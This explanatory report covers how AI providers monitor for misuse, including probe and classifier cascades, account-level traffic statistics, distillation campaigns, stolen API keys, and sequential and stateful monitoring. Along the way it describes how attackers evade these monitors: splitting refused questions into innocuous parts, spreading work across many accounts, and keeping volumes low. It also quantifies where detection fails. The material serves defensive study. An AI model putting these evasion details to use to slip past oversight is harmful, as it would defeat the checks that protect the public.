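The costs show why they went further. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the first stage costs about 0.33 units for every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.1. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the bill, and the best way to save money is to replace it with a probe. In the final system, a probe watches every exchange and passes 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The system then combines the two results:

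final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The probe's score still counts at the second stage because its mistakes differ from the classifier's. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. Anthropic's researchers later found that the scores of their probe and classifier were correlated, but less closely than those of two text classifiers. This reduces the problem of stages repeating each other's false alarms but doesn't eliminate it.

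In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored requests without affecting the answers.

| System | Computing relative to the older pair | Share of production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
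| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system's main advantages over the single exchange classifier are that it needs about 40 times less computing and is more resistant to attack, though it flags slightly more traffic. Its 0.05% flag rate is far below the 0.38% of 2025, but most of that improvement doesn't seem to come from the probe, because Anthropic's newer build of the older design had already reached 0.073%. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers trying to defeat the system found one serious vulnerability and no method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

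These results don't measure the system's recall on real misuse, because nobody knows how many harmful requests were in the December traffic. The flag rate may also slightly overstate the false positive rate, since some flags may have been right. At the invented provider's 10 million conversations a day, a 0.05% flag rate would produce 5,000 flags, and at most 100 of them could be correct if 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful. Stopping 5,000 answers a day may be tolerable where the danger is a weapon capable of mass killing, but the flags would be a poor basis for closing 5,000 accounts.

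Google DeepMind's cascade scores each prompt with a probe and applies two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a judge. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

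### Finding the harmful step

An agent's session may contain hours of ordinary work and a few harmful actions. The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI presented in November 2026, is designed to locate those actions. Its developers divided sessions into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks. The probe also has a small memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token, so its score can depend on what came earlier in the session.

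With at most 5% of benign validation sessions flagged, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the text monitor, which used Kimi K3 as a judge, caught 72.7%. The two were nearly equal on whole sessions, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's advantage was therefore mostly in locating harm within a session, which matters to a provider that wants to stop one step and let the rest of the work continue. When the developers tightened the limit to 1%, the share of harmful chunks caught fell to 65.0% for the probe and 27.7% for the text monitor.

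The comparison somewhat favours the probe. It had specialised training, while Kimi K3 is a general model working from instructions. The labels came from a more elaborate language-model judge, and the developers excluded chunks for which that judge gave no definite label. On single requests outside a session, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

The probe may also flag a session only after some of the damage is done. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, its first flag came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795, or about 28%. It never flagged the remaining 168. A late flag can still prevent further harm.

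### What a 5% false positive rate is good for

Suppose the invented provider ran the Iris probe on 10 million agent sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. At a 5% false positive rate, it would flag about 94 of the harmful sessions and 500,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 5,000 would be correct. The probe would still be useful as a first stage, because a more careful monitor would then have to check only a twentieth of the traffic, including about 94 of the 100 harmful sessions.

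The same flags would be far too unreliable to justify a ban. They would produce half a million false accusations a day, and frequent users would accumulate them. If false flags were random, an honest developer would have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one in 100 sessions. In practice, they would fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security testers.

The 5% rate is also only a target set on one collection of sessions. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another collection, but 6.9% of the harmless sessions from real deployments in its own test set. A provider has to measure the rate on its own traffic to know how much work the second stage will get.

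### How detectors age

A monitor trained on past misuse can miss more as users change their methods. Piet and colleagues measured this for jailbreak detection using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

Paying people to label every new prompt would be very expensive, so the researchers retrained the detector each week on its own labels for that week's prompts. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and matched retraining on correct human labels. It worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so the previous week's detector could still recognise most new variations, and retraining on those helped it recognise the following week's.

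The method depends on having enough human labels at the start. When the researchers used one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. When it also retrained monthly instead of weekly, it was hardly better than a detector that never retrained. The detector also handled sudden changes poorly. Against two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A slower check, which tested whether a suspicious prompt also worked for other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%, though at a false positive rate of 1% on the main data.

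The 0.3% figure probably makes the method look better than it would be in deployment. The jailbreaks were reusable, single-message prompts from 2023, many sampled according to their popularity on a public website, and the study assumed that attackers were not trying to evade this particular detector. An attacker who is trying to evade it can change tactics faster than the popular public prompts change. The provider then needs new human labels, or some other source of known misuse, to find out that its detector is missing newer attacks.

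### What the score leaves out

Retraining a monitor can't add evidence that the conversation doesn't contain, such as the user's real purpose. If a payroll clerk and a fraudster send the same text, a probe on the model's activations can't distinguish them any better than a text monitor can, because the same text produces the same activations.

The score also leaves out the account's other conversations. If one account requests the payroll email in the names of forty employers, a threshold low enough to flag any one of those requests would also flag every clerk who asked for the same email.

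## What accounts and traffic patterns reveal

Even without a monitor that recognises phishing, a provider can notice when an account requests the same payroll email forty times in one night. It only has to count the requests and compare the total with what is normal for similar accounts.

In 2020, before today's chatbots, Javadi and colleagues proposed in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* that companies renting out ready-made AI functions, such as face recognition and translation, look for patterns of use that call for scrutiny. They named these patterns "misuse indicators" in a follow-up a year later. For example, a customer who sends thousands of different faces a day to a face-recognition service may be running a surveillance system, though no single photograph would show it. Javadi and colleagues treated an indicator as a reason to look further,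 not as proof.

### Volume, timing and sudden change

The simplest statistic compares a count with its expected value:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies. If accounts on a certain plan send an average of 60 requests a day with a standard deviation of 30, an account that sends 600 is 18 standard deviations above the average (z = 18). The expected value has to come from similar accounts, because a daily count that is low for a software company would be extremely high for a student.

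In a September 2026 joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing an account's usage with its subscription and watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use and for traffic on the scale of a large company's. CyberInsider also mentions round-the-clock activity, which a provider can measure by counting the hours of the day in which an account sends requests. Such activity suggests automation, but an honest developer may leave an agent working overnight, and a new subscriber with a deadline may reach the usage limit on the first day.

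The provider can also use the same formula to compare an account with its own past. An account that usually sends 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 20, has a z of 15 on a day it sends 400, even if 400 is ordinary for accounts of its type. The customer may have been hacked or may just have launched a product. New accounts have no past, so the provider has to compare them with other accounts.

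### Shared details and matching prompts

Two accounts may have the same payment card, phone number, network address or device. The provider can count these matches, but it should give rare ones more weight. If 1 in 1,000 pairs of unrelated accounts share a network address and 1 in 10 million share a payment card, a card match is 10,000 times less likely to occur by coincidence. Either match may still be innocent, since a company can pay for fifty employees' accounts with one card, and a university can put thousands of people behind one network address.

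Finding near-identical prompts requires a measure of similarity. The provider can convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the distance between two embeddings a and b is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Two payroll requests that differ only in the employer's name would have a distance close to 0. The provider can then count how many accounts sent prompts within a small distance of each other on the same day. A high count may come from one person with many accounts, but also from a teacher who gave 200 students the same exercise, or from a prompt that became popular on social media. Apps add the same standing instructions to every user's request, so the provider has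 to remove those before comparing prompts.

### Repeated refusals and Azure's monitoring

Refusals show what a user tried to get. If the model refuses 1 in 200 requests from ordinary accounts, an account with 40 requests should have 0.2 refusals on average, so eight refusals would be 40 times the expected number. However, people often rephrase a refused question and try again, so all eight may concern one question. Counting distinct refused questions is fairer, though a toxicologist or a security tester could still have many. The count also misses harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

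Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure combines its classifiers' labels with counts for each customer. A component called Abuse Pattern Capture looks for patterns by applying "algorithms and heuristics" to data such as the frequency and severity of the labelled content.

Traffic volume helps a provider interpret classifier labels. Suppose the classifiers label 50 answers as violent for each of two customers in one week. If the first customer sent 100,000 requests and the second sent 200, the label applies to 0.05% of the first customer's answers and 25% of the second's. The second customer is worth a closer look, though it could be a small publisher of crime novels.

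An Azure customer may have thousands of users, and a few of them can make the whole account look abusive. Microsoft offers customers a report that lists end users with a pattern of abuse and tracks their number over time. The report relies on user information that customers send with their requests, so it cannot distinguish between users if the customer sends none.

### When millions of accounts are tested

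A provider that checks 5 million accounts on 20 signals every day runs 100 million tests a day. If each test has a 1-in-10,000 chance of flagging an ordinary account as unusual, there will be about 10,000 false flags a day. If the tests are also independent, an ordinary account has a 52% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. Statisticians call this buildup of false positives the multiple-testing problem.

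The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false mark by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% a day, the provider would have to ignore any result with more than a 1 in 2 billion probability of arising by chance. If counts followed a bell curve, an account would be marked only if its count were about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. The provider would then miss many real cases that are only moderately unusual.

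The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, allows some false marks but limits their expected share. The provider ranks the test results from least to most likely to arise by chance. If p_k is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one ranked k, m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of false marks, the provider finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ q × k / m

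and marks the first k results. With 100 million tests and a limit of 10%, 1,000 results could qualify if each had a probability of at most 1 in a million. Chance alone would produce about 100 results that extreme, leaving about 900 with some other cause.

The number of tests grows much faster when a provider compares accounts with each other. Five million accounts form about 12.5 trillion pairs. If only one unrelated pair in a billion matched by coincidence, the provider would still find about 12,500 false matches.

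These corrections also depend on knowing how ordinary usage varies, and extreme values are more common in real usage than a bell curve predicts. One developer who starts a large agent job can exceed the daily average by dozens of standard deviations. A provider can reduce the problem by basing its thresholds on past traffic and checking each marked account again on new data. The second check removes most accounts that were marked by coincidence, but not those with innocent habits, such as running a nightly batch job. Even if a provider corrected perfectly for chance, the accounts still marked would be unusual, but most of them might have done nothing wrong.

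### 151 million exchanges with Claude

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Covertly distilling a competitor's model violates the competitor's terms, and the copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Each request can look harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send that prompt, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

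Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes the largest campaign the company has measured. Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day, and attributes them to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. Each request included the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. According to Anthropic, the operators turned the results into training data for three versions of Qwen and also used Claude to help build Alibaba's systems for developing models.

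At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy coding agent could match. The provider can detect the campaign from its total volume once it connects the accounts, and it can connect them through the fixed instruction they share. Thousands of unrelated customers would not write the same instruction by chance. They might all use the same app, but an app developer would normally have no reason to spread its traffic over thousands of accounts with false identities. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. A provider can also use such a move to link the two groups.

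Smaller campaigns can show the same coordination. In February, Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about a thousandth of the later Alibaba figure. The accounts behind those exchanges had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Another company, MiniMax, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many honest customers also switch on release day, so a quick switch is useful evidence only in combination with other signals.

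Volume is a much poorer guide when a campaign uses real people's questions. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. Because the prompts came from many different people, they would also have varied far more than Alibaba's. A provider would have to find such a network mainly through how its accounts were created, paid for and connected. Anthropic looks for irregularities of this kind in account metadata, then tries to attribute the network to an organisation so that it can act against all the accounts together.

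### How firm the attribution is

Traffic can show that thousands of accounts work together, but identifying who controls them takes more evidence, and showing that a particular model was trained on their output takes even more. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in the attribution to Alibaba. In its February cases, it relied on matching network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this because the logs are private.

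The published totals also differ. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. The September figure covers a later, overlapping period. The traffic may have grown steeply over the summer, or Anthropic may have linked more of it to Alibaba after June.

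Alibaba had not answered questions about the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on it for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) says that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the US agencies' advisory, which came out two days before Anthropic's September report. China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory by calling the US claims groundless and describing distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). This general defence of distillation does not address the reported use of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Some researchers were also sceptical of similar claims about Moonshot's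 Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence, as Shen (2026) reported in July in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with each request, and the provider uses it to identify and bill the account. Anyone who steals the key can send requests as that customer.

The September report describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In several of them, the attackers stole their targets' AI keys, and they used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation, while one of them kept developing an online shop for stolen payment-card records. Anthropic points out that criminals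 can sell a stolen key or use it for computing at someone else's expense, and that it helps hide them because the activity appears in the provider's records as the key owner's. The attackers took the keys from customers' systems and did not break into Anthropic's own.

When someone steals a customer's API key, the customer's normal traffic can hide the thief's. Suppose the customer sends 50,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 5,000, and the thief adds 2,000. The total rises by only 0.4 standard deviations, which is within ordinary daily variation. If the customer normally sent 200 requests a day with a standard deviation of 40, the same theft would raise the total by 50 standard deviations. Theft is therefore harder to detect from request volume when the key belongs to a large customer. The account also looks trustworthy because it has a long history and a valid method of payment.

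The topics of the requests may change more than their number, but an average can hide this too. If a share s of the requests comes from the thief, the account's average embedding becomes

(1 − s) × customer's average + s × thief's average

In the example, s is about 4%, so the average moves only 4% of the way towards the thief's topics. Comparing each request, or each small group of requests, with the customer's past requests reveals much more. For example, it would show that a key an insurance company had always used for claims letters was suddenly also being used for network scans.

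A provider can combine this with other changes, such as a network the customer has never used, different client software, or use of one key from two distant places at once. Each can have an innocent explanation, since the customer may have moved to another cloud company, hired contractors abroad or begun testing its own security. The provider can check these more easily than most explanations by asking the customer, who has a strong reason to help. If the key was stolen, banning the customer's account would punish the victim of the theft.

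### Looking for patterns nobody has listed

A provider has to choose these signals in advance, and OpenAI learned with GPT-3 how incomplete such a list can be. In December 2024, Anthropic presented Clio, a system that groups conversations by topic so that staff can see how people use Claude without reading the conversations.

Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings and groups them, choosing group centres that minimise the total squared distance between each embedding and its nearest centre. Claude then gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups into broader categories. To protect privacy, the published design discards groups with too few accounts or conversations and checks the descriptions for personal information.

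Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, revealed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke Anthropic's rules even though no single conversation did, and the company removed the accounts. Clio's groups can also reveal false alarms. Anthropic found that its classifiers sometimes flagged people planning fights in role-playing games.

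Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. It has also used summaries to check individual accounts for misuse. In the method described in *Building safeguards for Claude*, a model summarises each of an account's interactions and then examines the summaries together. This can find an account whose conversations are harmful only in combination, which a map of topics across all users could easily miss.

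Clio is much better at finding large patterns than rare ones. If 1 in 100,000 conversations were harmful, a million conversations would include about ten harmful ones. If those ten were about different subjects, Clio would put them in ten different groups, each made up almost entirely of legitimate use.

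## How weak signals are combined across conversations and accounts

A conversation too ambiguous to justify a flag on its own can still count towards one if the provider combines it with others. The standard method is sequential testing, in which the tester decides after each new piece of evidence whether to stop or wait for more.

### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the best-known test of this kind. For monitoring, it compares two explanations of an account's conversations: misuse and legitimate use. Let p₁(x) be the probability that an account engaged in misuse produces a conversation like x, and p₀(x) the probability that a legitimate account does. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio. To combine several conversations, the provider multiplies their ratios or, equivalently, adds the logarithms:

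S_n = log(p₁(x₁)/p₀(x₁)) + log(p₁(x₂)/p₀(x₂)) + … + log(p₁(x_n)/p₀(x_n))

The provider flags the account if the sum reaches an upper bound A, clears it if the sum falls to a lower bound B, and otherwise waits for the next conversation. The bounds depend on the errors the provider will accept. If α is the chance of flagging a legitimate account and β the chance of clearing one engaged in misuse, then approximately

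A = log((1 − β)/α) and B = log(β/(1 − α))

For α = 1 in 100,000 and β = 10%, A is about 11.4 and B about −2.3.

Neyman and Pearson showed that the likelihood ratio gives the best test for a fixed amount of evidence. Wald's test is the best when evidence is still arriving. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), a review of later work, if the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, no test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average, whichever explanation is true.

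### Eleven conversations from one account

Suppose the odds that an account is engaged in misuse are 1 to 100,000, and it requests a payroll email. If such a request is three times as likely under misuse, the odds rise to 3 to 100,000, still far too low to act on. But if the account has eleven independent conversations of this kind, the combined ratio is 3¹¹, or 177,147, and the odds rise to about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. Each conversation adds 1.10, the natural log of 3, to the sum. Ten bring the sum to 11.0, just below the upper bound, and the eleventh brings it to 12.1.

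If the same eleven conversations come from eleven accounts, each account stays at 3 to 100,000, because the provider doesn't know that the conversations belong together.

Ordinary conversations also count as evidence. Suppose 30% of conversations from fraudsters' accounts look like the payroll request, compared with 10% from legitimate accounts. A conversation that doesn't look like it then has a ratio of 70% to 90%, or 0.78, and subtracts 0.25 from the sum, so between four and five ordinary conversations cancel one suspicious one. On average, a fraudster's sum would rise by only 0.15 per conversation, so it would take about 74 conversations to reach the upper bound, while a legitimate account's sum would fall by 0.12 per conversation.

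Checking an account repeatedly usually increases the chance of a false flag. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem. If the provider flags an account only when the combined ratio reaches 1/α, the chance that it ever flags a given legitimate account is at most α, however often it checks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies this bound to a related task, scoring a language model's work after each step to detect when it is heading for a wrong answer.

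### Catching a change in behaviour

Wald's test assumes that an account is either engaged in misuse or not, from its first conversation to its last. But a thief may take over an account with a long innocent history. After 1,000 legitimate conversations, the sum in the example would average about −116. Even if the provider ignored the lower bound and kept adding to the sum, the thief could hold about 830 conversations before it reached 11.4.

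CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. The sum starts at W₀ = 0, and after each conversation the provider computes

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log(p₁(x_n)/p₀(x_n)))

and flags the account when W_n reaches a threshold h. A long innocent history no longer protects the thief, who would have about 74 conversations instead of 830. The provider also needs to store only one number per account. An older method, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) attributes to Walter Shewhart, compares only the latest observation with a threshold, much as a monitor does when it scores each conversation by itself. It can miss a small change that persists for a long time.

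Resetting the sum has a cost, because a legitimate account that stays active long enough will eventually be flagged by bad luck. The provider therefore has to choose an acceptable average number of conversations between false flags, γ, instead of a total chance of error. A threshold of log γ keeps the average at or above γ. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the approximate delay before CUSUM detects a real change:

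delay ≈ log γ / D

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change. The same paper notes that CUSUM has the shortest possible delay in the worst case for any given γ.

In the example, D is 0.15. With one false flag per million conversations, the delay is about 90 conversations. A provider that handles 10 million conversations a day would then get about ten false flags a day. Making false flags ten times rarer would add only about 15 conversations to the delay. But if the suspicious conversations were less distinctive, so that D was half as large, the delay would double.

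### When conversations are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each conversation adds new evidence. Suppose the clerk dislikes the first draft of the payroll email and starts ten new conversations to get a better one. After asking once, a clerk may be just as likely as a fraudster to ask again. If so, the ten later conversations each have a ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 100,000. A provider that treated all eleven conversations as independent would calculate odds of 1.8 to 1, which is 59,049 times too high.

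The correct ratio for each conversation takes the earlier ones into account:

p₁(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}) / p₀(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

The vertical bar means "given". According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, the statistician Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that Wald's test remains close to the best possible for dependent observations if the provider uses these ratios, the average of their logarithms settles down quickly enough as observations accumulate, and the permitted error rates are very small. These ratios are hard to estimate because the provider would have to know how often legitimate users rephrase a request, return to a subject or run the same script every night, and how often people engaged in misuse do the same.

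Monitor errors are also correlated within an account. If a classifier mistakes one scene in a crime novel for a plan, it will probably make the same mistake on the next forty scenes, and the novelist's account will soon look far more suspicious than any single conversation. Small errors in the ratio compound. If the true ratio in the example were 2.5 instead of 3, eleven independent conversations would give odds of about 1 to 4 rather than 1.8 to 1.

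A provider can reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates, counting several conversations about the same task as one, and limiting how much any one kind of signal can add. Each of these steps also makes the monitor slower to flag real misuse.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts

Distributed misuse is a harmful project spread over several conversations or accounts so that no single one reveals it. Stateful monitoring is designed to detect such projects by keeping a record of earlier conversations and evaluating new ones together with them.

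Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test for both the misuse and the defence. They needed questions that capable models refuse, so that users would have a reason to disguise them, and that are too hard for weaker models without safeguards, so that users would need the capable ones. Existing question sets did not meet both requirements. For example, two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading set on dangerous knowledge.

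The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions into more harmful ones, producing 4,800 candidates. They kept 4,042 whose answers several strong models agreed on, narrowed those to the 1,227 that Claude refused, and then narrowed those to the 50 biology questions that weaker models usually got wrong. They also made a set of cybersecurity questions. When they split the refused questions into innocuous parts, capable models often gave enough help to answer the originals.

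Prompts from these split questions were hard to classify one at a time. Llama Guard 3, a small classifier that anyone can download, rated a random prompt from a harmful question as more harmful than a random one from a harmless question only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After further training on prompts of this kind, it reached 76%.

Brown and colleagues then classified users rather than individual prompts. They scored each prompt separately and kept up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring prompts, however old, so that earlier evidence would not drop out as it would if they used only the latest prompts. A language model read this list, starting with the most suspicious prompt, and labelled the user as harmful or benign. In tests on simulated users with between 10 and 400 prompts each, the list raised the ranking score of Llama 3 70B, a larger model, from 71% to 86%. The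 trained Llama Guard improved only from 76% to 79%, so the benefit depends on how well the model can interpret many prompts together. People trying to avoid detection could still raise the false positive rate considerably.

Unlike Wald's sum, the list omits most evidence of innocence. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts, an honest user with 400 prompts will have about 20 false alarms, and all of them may appear on the list. The other 380 prompts would count heavily in the user's favour in Wald's test, but the list leaves most of them out. The language model's input should at least include the number of prompts the list was drawn from.

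The defence also depends on a stable account identity, because the provider must connect all of a user's prompts across sessions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person could use several accounts. They argue that opening accounts repeatedly takes time and money, may require different payment details, and may itself create a pattern the provider can notice. They suggest that providers consider stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to obtain. Even so, if a user divides a project among eleven unconnected accounts, each account's list contains only a small part of the evidence.

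### Deciding which accounts belong together

If a payment card or device connects the eleven accounts, the provider can combine their evidence as if they were one account. Without such a link, the provider can create misleading evidence by grouping accounts because they already look suspicious. If 5 million accounts each have one conversation a day, and 10% of ordinary conversations resemble the payroll request, about 500,000 accounts will match every day. Any eleven of them would have a combined ratio of 177,147, even though almost all of the matching accounts belong to honest, unconnected users.

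The provider therefore needs a reason to group accounts that doesn't depend on their suspicion scores, such as unusually similar requests. It also has to know how often groups of ordinary users send requests that are just as similar. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied this using public logs of real chats, treating each network address as an account. Khilar added distillation campaigns of 50 accounts to the logs, with each account sending only as many queries as a typical account did that week.

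The group-level test summarises the topics of each account's queries, compares them with the previous month's traffic, and looks for accounts that differ from it in the same way. It then compares the most closely coordinated group with the groups found in earlier weeks. Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 weeks of data not used to develop it. The three main versions caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier weeks, monitors that examined accounts one at a time had caught almost none.

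Ordinary users coordinate too, for instance when a whole class works on the same exercise, so, as Khilar points out, a campaign stays hidden unless it is more unusual than every ordinary group active that week. When Khilar simulated harmless groups running a standard mathematics test through three or ten accounts, one version of the detector flagged them in about 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged campaigns. Someone therefore still has to determine the purpose of any coordination the detector finds. By one measure, coordination among ordinary users roughly doubled between two periods of the same logs, so a provider has to keep measuring it.

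The results also depend on the share of accounts the campaign controls. Its 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of each test population, but would be only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive enough and reliably limited false alarms.

Still, once a provider has linked some accounts, group-level tests can find others in the same campaign. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, the test recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. This result is optimistic because Khilar also gave the test the campaign's size and chose its thresholds with the correct answers available. Without any known accounts to start from, one version of the test produced lists that were 94% to 100% correct but included only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

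Wald's theory also indicates how long a campaign can run before the provider detects it. Khilar gives the average detection time for the best possible sequential test as about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where ln is the natural logarithm and D is now the average log-likelihood ratio per week during a campaign. With a false alarm limit (α) of 1% and D = 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. If the campaign resembles ordinary use more closely and D falls to 0.1, detection takes about 46 weeks, and if D is zero, no such test can detect it.

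### A monitor that compares accounts in real time

Comparing each new request with every stored conversation would be too slow for a service that has to answer immediately. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoid this by comparing it with a much smaller number of clusters. Their monitor works in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
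2. A second model computes an embedding of the conversation.
3. The system compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster. The conversation joins the closest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, without exact duplicates and with the highest scores first.
5. A language model acting as a judge reads the most suspicious entries and decides whether to allow the current request. This happens only if the request itself has a fairly high score, or if the cluster contains several suspicious entries whose highest scores add up to more than a set threshold.

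The threshold in the last step resembles Wald's upper bound, since several moderate scores can trigger a review that none would trigger alone. But the scores are not log-likelihood ratios, and low ones do not subtract anything, so the threshold has no guaranteed error rate. Brown and colleagues set it using separate data. To address dependence between conversations, they remove duplicates so that the same text doesn't count twice, and they instruct the judge to treat repetition within one session as weaker evidence than similar activity across several.

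To test the monitor, the researchers gave AI agents difficult cybersecurity exercises and split each one across several accounts. They mixed the resulting conversations with recorded coding and web-browsing sessions, using 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. The standard and stateful monitors used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
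|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a looser setting with 100 benign conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns while refusing 4.30% of benign conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. The stateful monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier, which matters when the later steps cause most of the harm. It added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic because few requests reached the judge.

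Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the standard monitor narrows as benign traffic grows very large. One likely reason is that more innocent conversations fall into each cluster and some score high, so the provider must raise the threshold to avoid constant reviews. The table doesn't show how quickly the advantage narrows, because the results for the smaller amount of traffic cover a range of false positive rates.

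### From simulated traffic to a real service

The simulated traffic contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, so attacks were about 1,000 times more common than in traffic where 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor wrongly refused about 400 conversations in the test. At the same rate, it would wrongly refuse about 147,000 a day for a provider with 10 million daily conversations. If 1 in 100,000 of those were harmful, the monitor could catch all 100 and still fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its refusals would be correct.

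The recall figures also can't be used directly in the formula for precision, because recall was measured per campaign and the false positive rate per conversation. The researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful conversation, it would catch 64% of campaigns with 20 such conversations. Catching a campaign this way may be enough to start an investigation, but the monitor would still have let most of the conversations through.

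The developers also ran a two-month adversarial test, which exposed weaknesses and led them to change the monitor. The test showed that repeated attempts leave traces across accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, even when the requests used ordinary jailbreaks, which it had not been designed to catch.

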